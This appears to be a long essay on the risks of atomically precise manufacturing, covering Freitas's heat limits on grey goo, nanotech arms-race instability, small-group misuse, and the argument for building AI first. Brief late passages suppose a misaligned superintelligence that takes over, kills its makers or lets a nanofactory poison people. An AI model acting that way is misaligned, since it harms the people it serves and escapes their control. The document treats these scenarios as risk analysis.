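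Living things would also grow back. Freitas estimated that the biosphere can replace between 0.4% and 10% of its mass each year, so machines that consumed it more slowly than that might never deplete it. He did not try to estimate how well organisms would compete with the machines or digest them. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Richard Jones on September 30, 2014* (2014), Jones thought it unlikely that manufactured machines could outperform organisms at the organisms' own tasks. The closest thing to grey goo that he could imagine working on was something like artificial bacteria. If he is right, Drexler's comparison with transistors fails and a replicator would be one more microbe, though possibly a dangerous one.

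### The heat limit

The strictest of Freitas's limits is waste heat. He used Drexler's estimate that making a kilogram of carbon-rich product by straightforward methods gives off about 100 megajoules. Machines that copy themselves every 100 seconds would then give off a megawatt per kilogram, and a tonne of them would give off a gigawatt, about the output of a large power station. Machines that copied themselves ten times more slowly would give off a tenth as much. The heat would therefore make a fast-replicating population easy to detect, and reducing it would require slower replication.

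For the whole planet, Freitas asked how quickly the last doubling could happen without pushing the average surface temperature above some value T. The Earth must radiate away both the sunlight it absorbs and the heat from the machines, which gives

t = E / (4πR²εσT⁴ − S)

Here t is the shortest time the last doubling can take, E is the heat it releases, R is the Earth's radius, ε measures how well the surface radiates (he used 0.97), σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, and S is the absorbed sunlight, 1.75 × 10^17 watts. He took the mass of living things as 5 × 10^15 kilograms, so at 100 megajoules per kilogram, E is 5 × 10^23 joules.

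With no machines, the formula gives a surface temperature of 281 kelvin. The real Earth is warmer because Freitas left out the greenhouse effect. At 285 kelvin, four degrees warmer, the planet would radiate about 10^16 watts more. Dividing E by that gives 5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 19 months, the source of his much-quoted figure of 20 months. He chose four degrees because he thought climate monitoring would detect that much warming immediately. This threshold is very insensitive, since 10^16 watts is roughly 500 times the power humanity uses.

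The result depends heavily on the energy the machines waste. These are Freitas's figures for the last doubling, converted from seconds:

| Average surface temperature | 100 MJ per kg | 10 MJ per kg | 0.1 MJ per kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 285 K (4 degrees warmer) | 19 months | 2 months | 14 hours |
| 300 K (19 degrees warmer) | 4 months | 12 days | 3 hours |
| 373 K (water boils) | 12 days | 1 day | 17 minutes |

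Once the machines reach the heat limit, each doubling must take twice as long as the one before, so the whole slow phase takes about twice as long as the last doubling. At 300 kelvin and 100 megajoules per kilogram, this comes to about seven months. The machines would reach the limit when they weighed about 50 million tonnes, or 0.001% of the biosphere, with 17 doublings still to go. Nearly all life would therefore still be uneaten when the planet began to overheat. By the same rule, the 20-month case would really take more than three years.

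### Is detection enough?

Freitas concluded that vigilant monitoring would give defenders time to act. He recommended continuous infrared surveillance from satellites, a long research programme on countermeasures and an immediate international moratorium on building machines that forage and copy themselves. He would have allowed software simulations to continue.

The programmer Hal Finney replied within weeks in *Freitas on Gray Goo* (Finney 2000). He welcomed the numbers but thought the conclusion much too reassuring. The 20-month case makes sense only if the machines must go unnoticed until they have finished, and people would notice the loss of New York even if they detected no warming. An attacker who did not mind being seen could let the planet get hotter and finish sooner.

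Finney also disputed the 100-megajoule figure. Freitas's own paper puts the waste for living plants at 38 megajoules per kilogram of carbon, so he was assuming that advanced machines would be less efficient than plants. At 10 megajoules, the seven months would shrink to about three weeks. Drexler had argued that 0.1 megajoules is possible in theory, although Freitas knew of no design that could achieve it.

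A later remark by Drexler gives Freitas some support. In a 2015 conversation with Open Philanthropy, Drexler guessed that a nanofactory using natural materials would need perhaps five or ten times the thermodynamic minimum energy. Freitas puts that minimum at about 33 megajoules per kilogram for diamond made from carbon dioxide, so the total would be between 165 and 330 megajoules per kilogram. Living matter is a richer starting material than carbon dioxide and would need less. For early machines, 100 megajoules per kilogram looks like a reasonable guess, but nobody has good grounds for estimating what mature ones would need.

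Finney's best point was that detecting an attack does not stop it. Freitas thought defenders had the advantage because they could build up their forces beforehand and because destroying a complex machine takes less effort than copying one. As an example of surveillance, he described about 10^21 microscopic monitors that would enter every plant, animal and fungal cell on Earth about once a year. Together they would occupy 1,000 cubic metres and use 10 gigawatts. Finney answered that this would be among the most sophisticated uses of nanotechnology imaginable, while the attacking machines in Freitas's paper were less efficient than a plant. People might well be able to build the attackers decades before the monitors.

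Four years later, Freitas and Merkle wrote that effective countermeasures should be feasible but would take significant effort to develop and deploy. They opposed a ban on research because they expected it to fail and to hold back the responsible groups who would work on defence. Bill Joy, the computer scientist who had called for giving up such research, objected to a protective "nanoshield". His objection is understandable because a fault in machines that enter every cell on Earth could itself be a catastrophe. Freitas's calculation is good evidence that a fast replicator could not spread secretly across the world, but much weaker evidence that anyone could stop it. His satellites would also have to be monitoring the Earth before the replicator began to spread.

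### Why a factory part would not run wild

*Unbounding the Future* (1991), by Drexler, Chris Peterson and Gayle Pergamit, compares a runaway replicator to a car that forages for fuel in the forest. Such a car would be harder to design than one that runs on petrol, cost more and break down more often. Nobody would build it by mistake while trying to build an ordinary car, because accidents can make machines crash or explode but do not give them complicated new abilities.

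Merkle made the same point about chemistry. A bacterium has to make all twenty amino acids and many other compounds from whatever it finds, which takes elaborate sets of enzymes. These abilities are worth almost any amount of time and energy to a bacterium, because it would die without them when conditions change. A factory machine receives its parts ready-made, so the same abilities would be a waste. If people do build replicators for industry, the book proposes never letting them run on an abundant natural compound.

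A nanofactory could take its carbon from the air for years without being able to move, hide or survive in the soil, even though it would seem to break that rule.

A harmless machine might also become dangerous by evolving. Bacteria evolve because some copying errors leave them alive and a few make them fitter. Engineers could design a machine so that almost any error stops it from working, and a part that never copies itself can't evolve because it has no descendants. Freitas saw one exception in experiments that deliberately try to breed free-living machines, perhaps with genetic algorithms (programs that vary designs at random and keep the best). He wanted to stop this kind of work, since a machine that escaped by accident would already have been bred to forage.

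In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) accepted that responsible engineers could make a species-destroying accident extremely improbable, but doubted whether circumstances would let them. Nuclear technology could be used only for power stations, which cannot destroy the planet, but governments also built thousands of warheads and put them on alert, which created a real risk of accidental war. Military users might accept dangers that no manufacturer would. A government might even make its weapons hard to control on purpose, to frighten an enemy. *Unbounding the Future* says that even armies would have almost no incentive to build a free-living replicator. That is probably true of a weapon meant for use, since it would also consume its owner's crops, but less clearly true of one meant as a threat.

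### How Drexler changed his mind

Drexler's view of what people would build changed more than his view of what physics allows. In 1986 he pictured factories full of tiny self-copying assemblers, so it seemed natural to fear that some might escape. By 1991 he and his co-authors were arguing that ordinary care could completely prevent such accidents and that abuse was the chief danger. In 2004 he and Phoenix published *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, which argues that manufacturers do not need self-replicating machines because factories without them would be simpler and more efficient.

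Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, called the scenario an "obsolete distraction", though he repeated that physical law does not forbid runaway replication. He said he had described a worst case in 1986 because he feared that the benefits would lead people to overlook the risks. He said that if he could start again, he would introduce desktop factories sooner and pick a less catchy name, such as "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication".

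Drexler had reasons to want the subject dropped. He complained that the fear of grey goo had hindered research, and that people in other branches of nanotechnology had denied his ideas to distance themselves from it. As early as 2000, Finney suspected that the Foresight Institute had made a political decision to play the danger down. Drexler's motives do not affect the argument about incentives, because anyone can check that a foraging machine would be a worse factory part than one that stays put. But the argument does not cover someone who wants a foraging machine for its own sake.

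### Deliberate release

Bostrom ranked the ways in which intelligent life on Earth might suddenly become extinct, roughly by probability. He put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, ahead of nuclear war and badly programmed superintelligence, and accidental grey goo sixth. He offered the order as a basis for discussion and made no calculation. His reasoning was that a destructive replicator seems considerably easier to develop than a worldwide defence against it, so there would probably be a vulnerable period in which one malicious person could do enormous harm. (Some writers hope that AI could shorten that period by designing the defence.)

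Very few people want to kill everyone, including themselves, but a few might be enough. *Unbounding the Future* (1991) predicts that if anyone were free to build anything, someone would eventually make a dangerous replicator, "if only out of sheer spite". In GiveWell's *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014* (2014), Phoenix also thought it likely that someone would try, but he took some hope from the many dangerous uses of biotechnology that nobody has pursued. *Unbounding the Future* gives a similar reason for hope, which is that no terrorist had even made a credible threat to destroy a city with nerve gas. In 1995, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin in the Tokyo underground and killed more than a dozen people. The attack showed that some groups do want mass murder, but also that they can fail badly at it even with sarin, which is far simpler to make than a replicator.

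The best protection against grey goo for now is that it would be hard to develop. Phoenix listed several advances it would need beyond a nanofactory, including a way to harvest materials and a mobile processor to turn them into feedstock, all small enough to be hard to clean up. No terrorist group could do that research from scratch. But this protection might not last. Once a government or a reckless laboratory had made one replicator work, other people might need only a copy of the design file and an unrestricted factory to build it, so the danger would depend on who could get such factories.

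Freitas's limits also protect less against an attacker than against an accident. An attacker can choose where to start and does not have to convert the whole biosphere, since destroying enough crops would be a catastrophe for humanity. Freitas conceded that machines meant to destroy life, rather than turn it into more machines, would be harder to deal with. He thought defenders would need to find them while they were still multiplying.

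Open Philanthropy ended its review highly uncertain whether grey goo is possible, how much atomically precise manufacturing would help anyone make it, and whether anyone would want to. Adam Marblestone, one of its scientific advisers, thought grey goo was unlikely to be a risk for decades at least. Phoenix expected other dangers to arrive significantly earlier. A group able to build a free-living replicator would probably have been able to mass-produce simpler weapons for years, and could choose whom to harm with them.

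## Could weapons made this way cause an existential catastrophe?

Weapons made by APM could plausibly lead to a war that kills billions of people, or leave one government in permanent control of everyone else. They are less likely to cause extinction, since armies try to defeat an enemy and have little reason to kill everybody, though a desperate government might build weapons capable of killing everybody. This assumes nanofactories that come close to Drexler's figures. Nobody appears to have published a detailed study of such weapons.

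### Why weapons worry specialists more than grey goo

Drexler and Phoenix told Open Philanthropy that other dangers from APM are more likely than grey goo, and an army would have little use for a machine that consumes everything. Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland made a similar point about a self-copying germ that kills people with certain DNA (*Nanotechnology and International Security*, Gubrud 1997). He thought such a germ was possible, but it would endanger its makers and probably be easy to defend against. It would also be useless against an enemy whose weapons run without people.

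APM could improve the ordinary weapons that governments already buy and make them cheaper. Phoenix and Mike Treder, who founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, describe some possibilities in their chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic 2008). One is an uncrewed aircraft that carries thousands of tiny aircraft, which spread out and find their own targets. They guess that a briefcase full of such weapons could kill a large share of the people in a stadium.

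### How an arsenal could grow in days

Today, a country that wants ten times as many missiles has to build factories, train workers and find suppliers, which takes years. Nanofactories could build more nanofactories. Phoenix told GiveWell that a factory able to copy itself in a day could yield a billion factories in a month. Phoenix and Treder think total capacity might double every few days if each factory also needs new power supplies and other equipment, though they call this speculative.

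Because the feedstock would be common, a government could not easily cut off a rival's supply. Weapons could also improve quickly, since engineers could test and correct a design within a day, and a prototype would cost no more than a mass-produced copy. Every factory could switch to a working design as soon as it received the file.

Writing the software might slow this down. Phoenix and Treder expect it to take most of the development effort for "smart" weapons, because adding a motor to a design is much easier than controlling that motor in a real robot. A country could therefore have thousands of tonnes of factories and nothing new to make with them, unless its engineers had prepared designs in advance.

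Energy also limits how fast an arsenal could grow. Phoenix calculated that a primitive nanofactory would use about 200 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of product. If the stock doubles every three days, growing from 500 to 1,000 tonnes takes about 1.4 gigawatts, roughly the output of one large power station. Growing from 500,000 to a million tonnes takes a thousand times as much, or about two-fifths of the world's current electricity supply. An arsenal of thousands of tonnes within weeks is consistent with these figures, but one of millions of tonnes would require the factories to build their own power plants first.

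### A week's head start

Gubrud's argument uses two terms from Cold War strategy. Arms race instability means that a country can gain a significant advantage by building weapons faster than its rival, so both have a reason to keep speeding up. Crisis instability means that whoever moves first in a confrontation, for example by attacking, gains a significant advantage in the fighting.

Suppose two countries have equally good nanofactories. Each begins with one tonne of new weapons and doubles its stock every three days, but country A starts a week before country B. After t days of building, a country has 2^(t/3) tonnes.

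| Day | A's stock (tonnes) | B's stock (tonnes) | Difference (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 14 | 25 | 5 | 20 |
| 21 | 128 | 25 | 103 |
| 28 | 645 | 128 | 517 |

If country A starts a week before country B and both double their stocks every three days, A's stock will be 2^(7/3), or about five, times as large as B's for as long as both keep doubling. If the stocks took a year to double, the same head start would put A only about 1% ahead. If they doubled every day, A would have 128 times as much as B. Gubrud considered machines that copy themselves in as little as fifteen minutes. At that rate, a country that started an hour late would be outnumbered sixteen to one. The faster the doubling, the more dangerous it is for either side to wait and see whether the other has started.

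A five-to-one advantage could be enough to win easily. In a simple model of combat that the engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War, every surviving weapon destroys enemy weapons at a constant rate. An army that outnumbers an equally effective enemy five to one then wins while losing about 2% of its force. Real wars are more complicated, but Gubrud also thought that a few-to-one advantage might make a surprise attack almost certain to succeed.

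But A's advantage would not last. If shortages of material or energy stop each country at 1,000 tonnes, A reaches that limit on day 30 and B catches up on day 37. A could win a war with few losses in the fourth week, but no longer in the sixth.

B also has a reason to attack early. On day 7, A has only five tonnes of new weapons, while B still has its aircraft and missiles. Every week that B waits, A's new arsenal grows fivefold. If A's leaders expect B to reason this way, they have even more reason to build in secret or strike first, so a war could start even though both governments prefer peace.

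### Would nuclear deterrence still work?

The example leaves out retaliation. During the Cold War, neither superpower could be sure of destroying all the other's nuclear weapons, so striking first would have been suicidal. If B could still destroy A's cities after being attacked, A's lead in new weapons would be worth much less.

Gubrud expected nuclear weapons to remain a powerful deterrent until APM was very advanced, but he described several ways APM could eventually weaken that deterrent. Cheap sensors could fill the oceans until nothing as large as a missile submarine could hide. Insect-sized sabotage machines could disable missiles in their silos. A country could also mass-produce interceptors and dig deep shelters for its whole population, perhaps within days.

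Rival machines would also mix in the sea and in orbit, where neither side could keep the other out. The average distance between neighbours falls with the cube root of their number, so an eightfold increase, which takes nine days in the example above, would halve it. An attacker could order all its machines to fire at the same moment, and the warning time would shrink as the fleets grew. Phoenix and Treder add that forces reacting at such speeds could escalate by accident.

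These dangers depend on one side gaining a large lead, and Gubrud doubted that any country would. He expected several countries to develop APM at about the same time, and he doubted that politicians would risk attacking a large nuclear arsenal. But he thought the fear of falling behind would be enough to start an arms race.

Phoenix and Treder were more worried. They thought that a lead of a few months might be decisive, and that the first country to develop APM might infer that it was first because no rival had attacked it. It would then be tempted to strike at once. There is some reason to doubt this, since the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union. But it had few bombs for much of that time and could not build many more quickly, whereas a country with APM might be able to multiply its weapons within a week.

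Umbrello and Baum (2018), in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, argue that an arms race might never happen. Of roughly 200 countries, they count ten that have built nuclear weapons, only two that raced each other without limit, and no comparable race in biological or chemical weapons. This is reasonable evidence that governments can hold back, but it is weaker than it looks. Nuclear weapons are slow and expensive to build and hard to make in secret, whereas Phoenix and Treder suggest that a starter nanofactory might be easier to smuggle than a stick of gum. The Soviet Union also ran a large secret biological weapons programme after signing the treaty that banned such weapons.

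The German physicist Jürgen Altmann reached a similar worry by studying nearer-term technology. In *Nanotechnology and Preventive Arms Control* (Altmann 2005), he assessed military uses of nanotechnology in general, such as tiny sensors and armed autonomous vehicles. He feared that all of them could lead to arms races and proliferation, and thought that armed autonomous systems in particular could make military confrontations less stable. One can therefore reach Gubrud's conclusion without assuming self-copying factories, but Altmann's work is little help in judging how much worse such factories would make things. Margaret Kosal was more sceptical, noting in *Military Applications of Nanotechnology* that nobody had yet produced the promised class of weapons that would change world politics.

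### Extinction, tyranny or recovery

Treder (2006) writes in *Nano-Guns, Nano-Germs, and Nano-Steel* that a war in which both sides have APM could last a fairly long time and kill billions, while a war in which only one side has it might end very quickly and leave the victor in command of the world.

Even a war that killed seven billion people would leave more than a billion alive, about as many as lived in 1800. Most of the weapons that Phoenix and Treder describe do not copy themselves, so they would eventually run out of fuel or targets. People in places of no military value would have a good chance of surviving, unless the war also ruined the climate or spread a disease. The survivors would probably rebuild, though nobody can be sure. Bostrom points out that people reduced to Stone Age conditions might be no harder to wipe out than any other animal species.

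A country losing an arms race in APM could cause extinction more directly. Gubrud expected nanomachines to be especially sensitive to radiation, so a country that could not match its rival's machines might try to disable them with radiation. It could use APM to build millions of nuclear warheads, or large radioactive devices that would make whole regions deadly to machines "and incidentally, life". This would require a government to prefer mutual destruction to defeat, or at least to threaten it and then lose control. This seems less likely than an ordinary war, but it is the clearest reason to think that an arms race in APM could kill everyone.

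A quick victory could also cause an existential catastrophe by leading to a permanent world dictatorship, even if everyone survived. Phoenix and Treder think that a government with APM could have the means to watch everyone and to commit genocide, and they count even "humane" subjugation as a terminal catastrophe if it is permanent.

A dictatorship would have to be permanent to be an existential catastrophe, and permanence is difficult to achieve. Bostrom says that humanity could recover from the horror of a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade, and past dictatorships have fallen because of foreign enemies, revolts or quarrels over succession. A world government would have no foreign enemies, and constant surveillance might prevent revolts, but APM would not obviously stop the rulers from quarrelling or dying. Umbrello and Baum mention the economist Bryan Caplan's view that such a dictatorship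 is unlikely as long as enough other groups also have APM. He may be right, but a world where several groups have APM is also the world where the arms race would occur.

### Destruction within reach of many

Small groups pose a separate problem, because threats of retaliation may not deter them. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom suggests that some future technology might almost guarantee the devastation of civilisation unless policing and world government become much stronger. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, which is far short of extinction.

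Two of Bostrom's types of vulnerability apply to APM. In a type-1 vulnerability, which he nicknames "easy nukes", a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the few people who want mass destruction can cause it. In a type-2a vulnerability, or "safe first strike", powerful states can devastate civilisation and have an incentive to do so. The arms race described above is type-2a, because a government could lose everything if only its rival built the weapons.

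APM would create a type-1 vulnerability only if many people could obtain unrestricted factories and designs for sufficiently destructive weapons. Phoenix and Treder point out that making a weapon in a fully automated factory would require no skill, although using it might. The size of each attack matters as much as the number of attacks. If a billion people owned unrestricted factories and one in ten million of them attempted mass murder each year, there would be 100 attacks a year. If each killed 10,000 people, a million people would die every year, which would be appalling but would not end civilisation. The attacks would reach Bostrom's threshold in a single year only if each killed about 12 million people.

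Nuclear and biological weapons could cause an existential catastrophe, though swarms of small drones might not be able to. Open Philanthropy worried that APM could make it much easier to produce centrifuges for enriching uranium. But a nanofactory could not make uranium, so a group would still need to obtain ore. For biological weapons, Phoenix and Treder say that better tools for working at the nanoscale could speed up the development of pathogens and also of tests and treatments. It is unclear whether attackers or defenders would gain more. Only something that spreads by itself, such as a pathogen or a replicator, would give a small group a realistic chance of causing extinction.

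There are some reasons for hope. Phoenix noted that petrol might once have sounded frightening as an incendiary weapon, yet selling it to everyone has not led to disaster. The economist Robin Hanson doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable to small groups, and stresses the dangers of relying too much on government to prevent this (*Vulnerable world hypothesis*, Hanson 2018). Umbrello and Baum expect better sensors to help authorities find hidden arsenals. But Phoenix thought weapons made by nanofactories would be much easier to attack with than to defend against, because there could be so many kinds.

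Small groups could also contribute to tyranny indirectly, because most governments would want to keep unrestricted factories away from their own citizens and hostile foreigners. Doing this thoroughly would require heavy surveillance at home and power over other countries, and a government might keep both after the threat had passed. Measures against one type of vulnerability can therefore worsen another. For example, restricting factories to a few governments would protect against terrorists but help those governments dominate everyone else.

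### How APM could reduce the danger

Weapons made with APM might also replace some of today's worst weapons. Umbrello and Baum observe that most governments now want precise weapons with small explosions, and that nuclear weapons are the opposite. High prices limit how many precise weapons a country can buy, but if APM made them cheap, the United States and Russia might feel safe enough to give up their nuclear arsenals. That would remove the risk of nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and causes worldwide famine.

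This would be a large benefit, but it conflicts with Gubrud's argument. A precise weapon that can replace a nuclear missile might also be able to destroy one in its silo. A country that feared this would probably build more nuclear weapons rather than give them up. Umbrello and Baum acknowledge that governments would be more likely to use precision weapons, but they do not discuss whether a surprise attack with such weapons could disarm a nuclear power. Disarmament seems more likely if both countries obtain the new weapons at about the same pace and are already on fairly good terms.

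Faster tests and vaccines made with APM would help against both natural and engineered pandemics. Phoenix and Treder add that cheap spacecraft could help deflect an asteroid. APM could also reduce climate change by making solar panels cheaper and building machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air.

Ending scarcity could make war either less or more likely. Poor countries could make goods they cannot afford to import, which might remove some causes of conflict. But countries that made everything at home would trade less, and so have one less reason to stay at peace. Gubrud thought they might then compete for the oceans, Antarctica and space, because APM would make those places worth exploiting. Rebuilding would also be cheaper, so a victor would lose less by going to war.

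### Umbrello and Baum's balance sheet

Umbrello and Baum tried to add up all the effects of APM on present and future people. They wrote the total value as a sum:

V = G + ε + M + Σ + A + S + X

The terms stand for material wealth, the environment, military affairs, other surveillance, AI, space travel and everything else. The direction and rough size of each were judged, but none was given a number.

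| Sector | Their judgement |
|---|---|
| Material wealth | Modest benefit, since extra goods matter less to people who are already rich |
| Environment | Very large benefit, mainly from limiting climate change |
| Military | Large benefit from nuclear disarmament and large harm from rogue states and terrorists; tentatively positive overall |
| Other surveillance | Unclear, because it could prevent attacks or support oppression |
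| AI | Probably harmful, because faster computers could leave less time to make AI safe |
| Space travel | Large benefit, but less urgent |
| Everything else | Unknown |

Umbrello and Baum set aside the less urgent and less certain items, which left two large benefits (the environment and nuclear disarmament) and two large harms (rogue actors and AI) that might roughly cancel out. They leaned towards a net benefit because climate change is well established, while the other risks are more speculative and depend mostly on things other than APM. They said the net effect could be harmful if the danger from rogue actors or AI turned out to be relatively large. They also warned that the effects depend on how people govern the technology, and that their sum ignores connections between the sectors.

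Their reason for leaning positive is fairly weak. A speculative risk can matter more than a certain one if it is much worse. Solar power has also become one of the cheapest sources of new electricity since 2018 without APM, so APM would now do less to limit climate change. Much of the benefit they count, such as greater wealth and milder warming, would improve people's lives but make little difference to whether humanity survives.

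APM could benefit society on average and still carry a serious risk of destroying it, so a net positive effect would not show that APM is safe. Someone who accepts Umbrello and Baum's verdict can also accept that APM could cause an existential catastrophe, and would have a strong reason to look for safeguards that keep the benefits.

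## Why has it been argued that advanced AI should come first?

Yudkowsky and Bostrom argued that advanced AI should come first because an aligned superintelligence could greatly reduce the danger from APM, while APM would do little to reduce the danger from AI. If people build both, the order therefore affects the total risk. This is a good argument for preferring AI first when all else is equal. It is a much weaker argument for building AI quickly, and it does not show that AI is needed to make APM safe.

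### How the argument developed

The earliest version of the argument appears in *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999), which proposed building a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a person and redesign itself until it was far more intelligent. Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology was the technology most likely to wipe out humanity. "To avoid losing," he wrote, "we need to outrace nanotechnology."

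He thought that, in principle, people should choose between actions by estimating how likely each action makes various futures, multiplying each probability by how good that future would be, and adding up the results. In practice he never did the arithmetic. He used rules of thumb drawn from it and thought it enough to get the relative sizes right to within a factor of ten. He expected nanotechnological weapons to destroy the world if nobody intervened, so he thought almost any route to a superhuman mind was better than none. Uploading, which means copying a person's mind into a computer, seemed to him decades too slow and hard to speed up, whereas AI was easy to invest in. He concluded that people could not be picky about the kind of superintelligence they got.

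Yudkowsky had little evidence for the forecast behind this conclusion. He admitted he found it hard to picture how the disaster would unfold, and he knew of no account of the stages nanotechnology would go through or how long the software for each would take. In the plan, he also paid little attention to the danger from AI, which he later considered much greater. At the time, he dreaded that a nervous board of directors would meddle with a nearly finished AI, and he wanted its engineers to make the decisions.

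Three years later, in *Existential Risks*, Bostrom made the argument more general. He thought governments probably could not stop a technology with large commercial potential, especially one that needs no rare materials or large factories. A ban on chemicals that damage the ozone layer may work well enough despite some violations, but a single violation of a ban on free-living replicators could be fatal. He thought people had more influence over how fast each technology develops, and so perhaps over the order in which technologies arrive. He therefore recommended slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, which he called differential technological development. For nanotechnology, this meant deploying defences before many independent groups could attack.

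Bostrom counted superintelligence among the protective technologies because it could help against many threats at once. It could advise governments and shorten the period between the first dangerous replicators and an adequate defence. As an illustration, if human engineers needed 10 years to develop a dangerous replicator and 30 years to develop a defence, people would be vulnerable for 20 years. If AI made all this research ten times faster, they would be vulnerable for only two years, although the danger would begin nine years sooner.

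The physicist Michael Nielsen objects in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024) that this benefit is not obvious, because superintelligence might help attackers more than defenders. If AI cut the attackers' work in the example from 10 years to one but the defenders' only from 30 years to 24, people would be vulnerable for 23 years instead of 20. Bostrom's argument therefore works only if AI saves defenders more years than attackers, which speeding up research in general might not do.

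In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) argued that superintelligence, if it comes before nanotechnology, may remove the risk that people will use nanotechnology in war or terrorism. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive its risks and then those of superintelligence. Bostrom thought that people would probably have to face the risks of superintelligence eventually, and concluded that the way to minimise the overall risk was to build it "with great care, as soon as possible".

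The same paper predicts that a superintelligence would quickly develop mature molecular manufacturing. Building AI first would therefore bring APM sooner, and the hope is that a competent and well-meaning superintelligence could manage it. Others see this prediction as a warning. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, lists nanotechnology among the destructive technologies that very rapid AI progress could bring. AI might start the arms race it was supposed to prevent if several rival governments had superintelligent AI when APM arrived.

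Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) extends the argument to other dangers. A superintelligence could deal with asteroids, supervolcanoes and natural pandemics, though Bostrom considers these risks fairly small over the relevant period. It would also reduce the risk of accidents with new technologies, because it would make fewer mistakes than people and be better at recognising when precautions are needed. This last benefit depends on alignment as well as competence, since a superintelligence that did not care about people might protect its own equipment from accidents but still let a nanofactory release substances that poison people.

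### State risk and step risk

The book also distinguishes two kinds of risk. A state risk comes from being in a certain situation, so the total risk grows the longer people stay in it. A step risk comes from a transition, and people face it once. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder 2021) uses the same distinction but calls step risk "transition risk", a term from the philosopher Toby Ord.

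Asteroids are a state risk, which means the total danger grows the longer we are exposed to it. A 0.1% chance each year that civilisation is destroyed becomes a chance of about 10% over a century, and a 1% chance each year becomes 63%. Building the first superintelligence is a step risk, which means the danger comes from the transition itself. Waiting does not by itself reduce that danger, but people can make the transition safer by preparing for it.

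*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares deciding when to develop superintelligence to deciding when to have heart surgery. A patient with severe heart disease has a small chance of dying on any given day, and these chances add up. Surgery carries a much larger risk all at once but may give the patient many more years of life. Waiting for a better surgeon could make sense, though the patient might die in the meantime.

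APM would involve both step and state risks. The step risk is that the first country to build nanofactories might be tempted to attack immediately. The state risks are war, which could break out in any year once several countries had nanofactories, and terrorists releasing a replicator, which could happen in any year without a defence. If the state risks came to 1% a year until an aligned AI ended them, the total would be nearly 10% with a ten-year gap between APM and AI, but only 1% with a one-year gap. The order matters much less if the two technologies arrive close together, unless most of the danger from APM comes in the first few weeks.

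According to *Superintelligence 27*, notes from an online reading group on Bostrom's book, Bostrom considers the state risks of the present world low compared with the step risk of AI. Kenzi Amodei questions this in the same notes because of the "Great Filter". About 10^22 stars are within sight of our telescopes, but nobody has seen any sign of a civilisation spreading among them. At least one step between a lifeless planet and such a civilisation must therefore be extremely hard. If that step is still ahead of us, something usually destroys or stops civilisations like ours. Amodei argues that the cause is probably not an AI that takes over and colonises space, because we would see the results. On this argument, we should worry more about dangers that come before AI, which could include APM.

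This would be a reason to build AI sooner, but a fairly weak one. An AI could kill its makers and never leave their planet. The hard step may also be behind us, since the origin of life or of complex cells might have been extremely unlikely. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom thought that we could infer little about our prospects from Great Filter arguments until biologists knew more about how improbable those steps were.

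### What APM would do to the risk from AI

Bostrom allowed one main exception to his claim that APM would do little about the risk from AI. APM would make uploading much easier, and some people think humanity would be safer if the first superintelligence were an uploaded human. The reading-group notes give reasons for and against this view. An upload might inherit human motives, and researchers might understand its abilities better than those of an AI designed from scratch. But humans are often not very nice, and nobody knows how an upload would behave once modified. Researchers trying to copy a brain might also learn just enough to build a brain-like AI that lacks human values. If uploads came first, they might still build an AI later, adding a second transition with its own risk.

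APM would probably also make AI more dangerous by making computers cheap. Drexler estimated that it could cut the power needed for a given computation by a factor of about a million. With that much computing, a developer could train larger systems and try many more designs, so powerful AI would arrive sooner and leave less time for safety research. The developer would also need to understand less about how intelligence works, because a crude method can succeed if it runs on enough hardware.

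According to the reading-group notes, small groups could also compete more easily, and they may care less about safety than large ones. When someone wrote the right program, there might already be enough computers to run it very fast or in millions of copies, so people would have less time to respond if it went wrong. Such a sudden jump would make it more likely that one AI or organisation gained control of the world. That could prevent later arms races, but it would be good only if whoever gained control was benevolent.

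Yudkowsky had noticed the same effect in 1999 but saw it as an opportunity. He recommended designing a "brute-force seed AI" in advance, so that it would be ready to run as soon as nanotechnology supplied the computers. He called this the most effective way to prepare for nanotechnology arriving first. His example of brute force was Deep Blue, the chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by examining vastly more moves than a human can. In effect, he wanted people to respond to one dangerous technology by rushing to build an AI they barely understood, which is what Bostrom later feared.

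How much this matters depends on how advanced AI already is when APM arrives. If developers could build superintelligence with ordinary chips, nanocomputers would come too late to affect the first transition to superintelligence. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Nick Bostrom* (2015), Bostrom listed faster AI development as one of three existential risks from nanotechnology, but said arms races and grey goo worried him more. He thought faster progress towards nanotechnology would probably increase existential risk overall.

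### The two orders in numbers

A short calculation shows how the argument works. Let *a* be the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, and *n* the probability that APM causes one if there is no aligned AI to help. Let *r* be the share of *n* that remains when an aligned AI exists. An *r* of 0.1 means that AI removes nine-tenths of the risk from APM. The total risk is then:

AI first: a + (1 − a)rn

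APM first: n + (1 − n)a

In the first line, people may die in the transition to AI, and if they survive it, they face the reduced risk from APM. In the second, they face the full risk from APM and then the risk from AI. If *a*, *n* and *r* are all 0.1, for example, the total risk with AI first is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 10.9%. With APM first, it is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19%.

The difference between the two totals is (1 − a)(1 − r)n, which is positive whenever AI removes some of the risk from APM and is not itself certain to cause a catastrophe. Having AI first would therefore be better even if AI were far more dangerous than APM, as long as AI's own risk is the same in either order. Nielsen observes that few people today would count work on superintelligence as differential technological development, perhaps because public worry has moved from nanotechnology to AI since 2002. Worry about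 AI is a good reason to doubt that anyone should speed it up, but a higher risk from AI does not by itself change which order is better.

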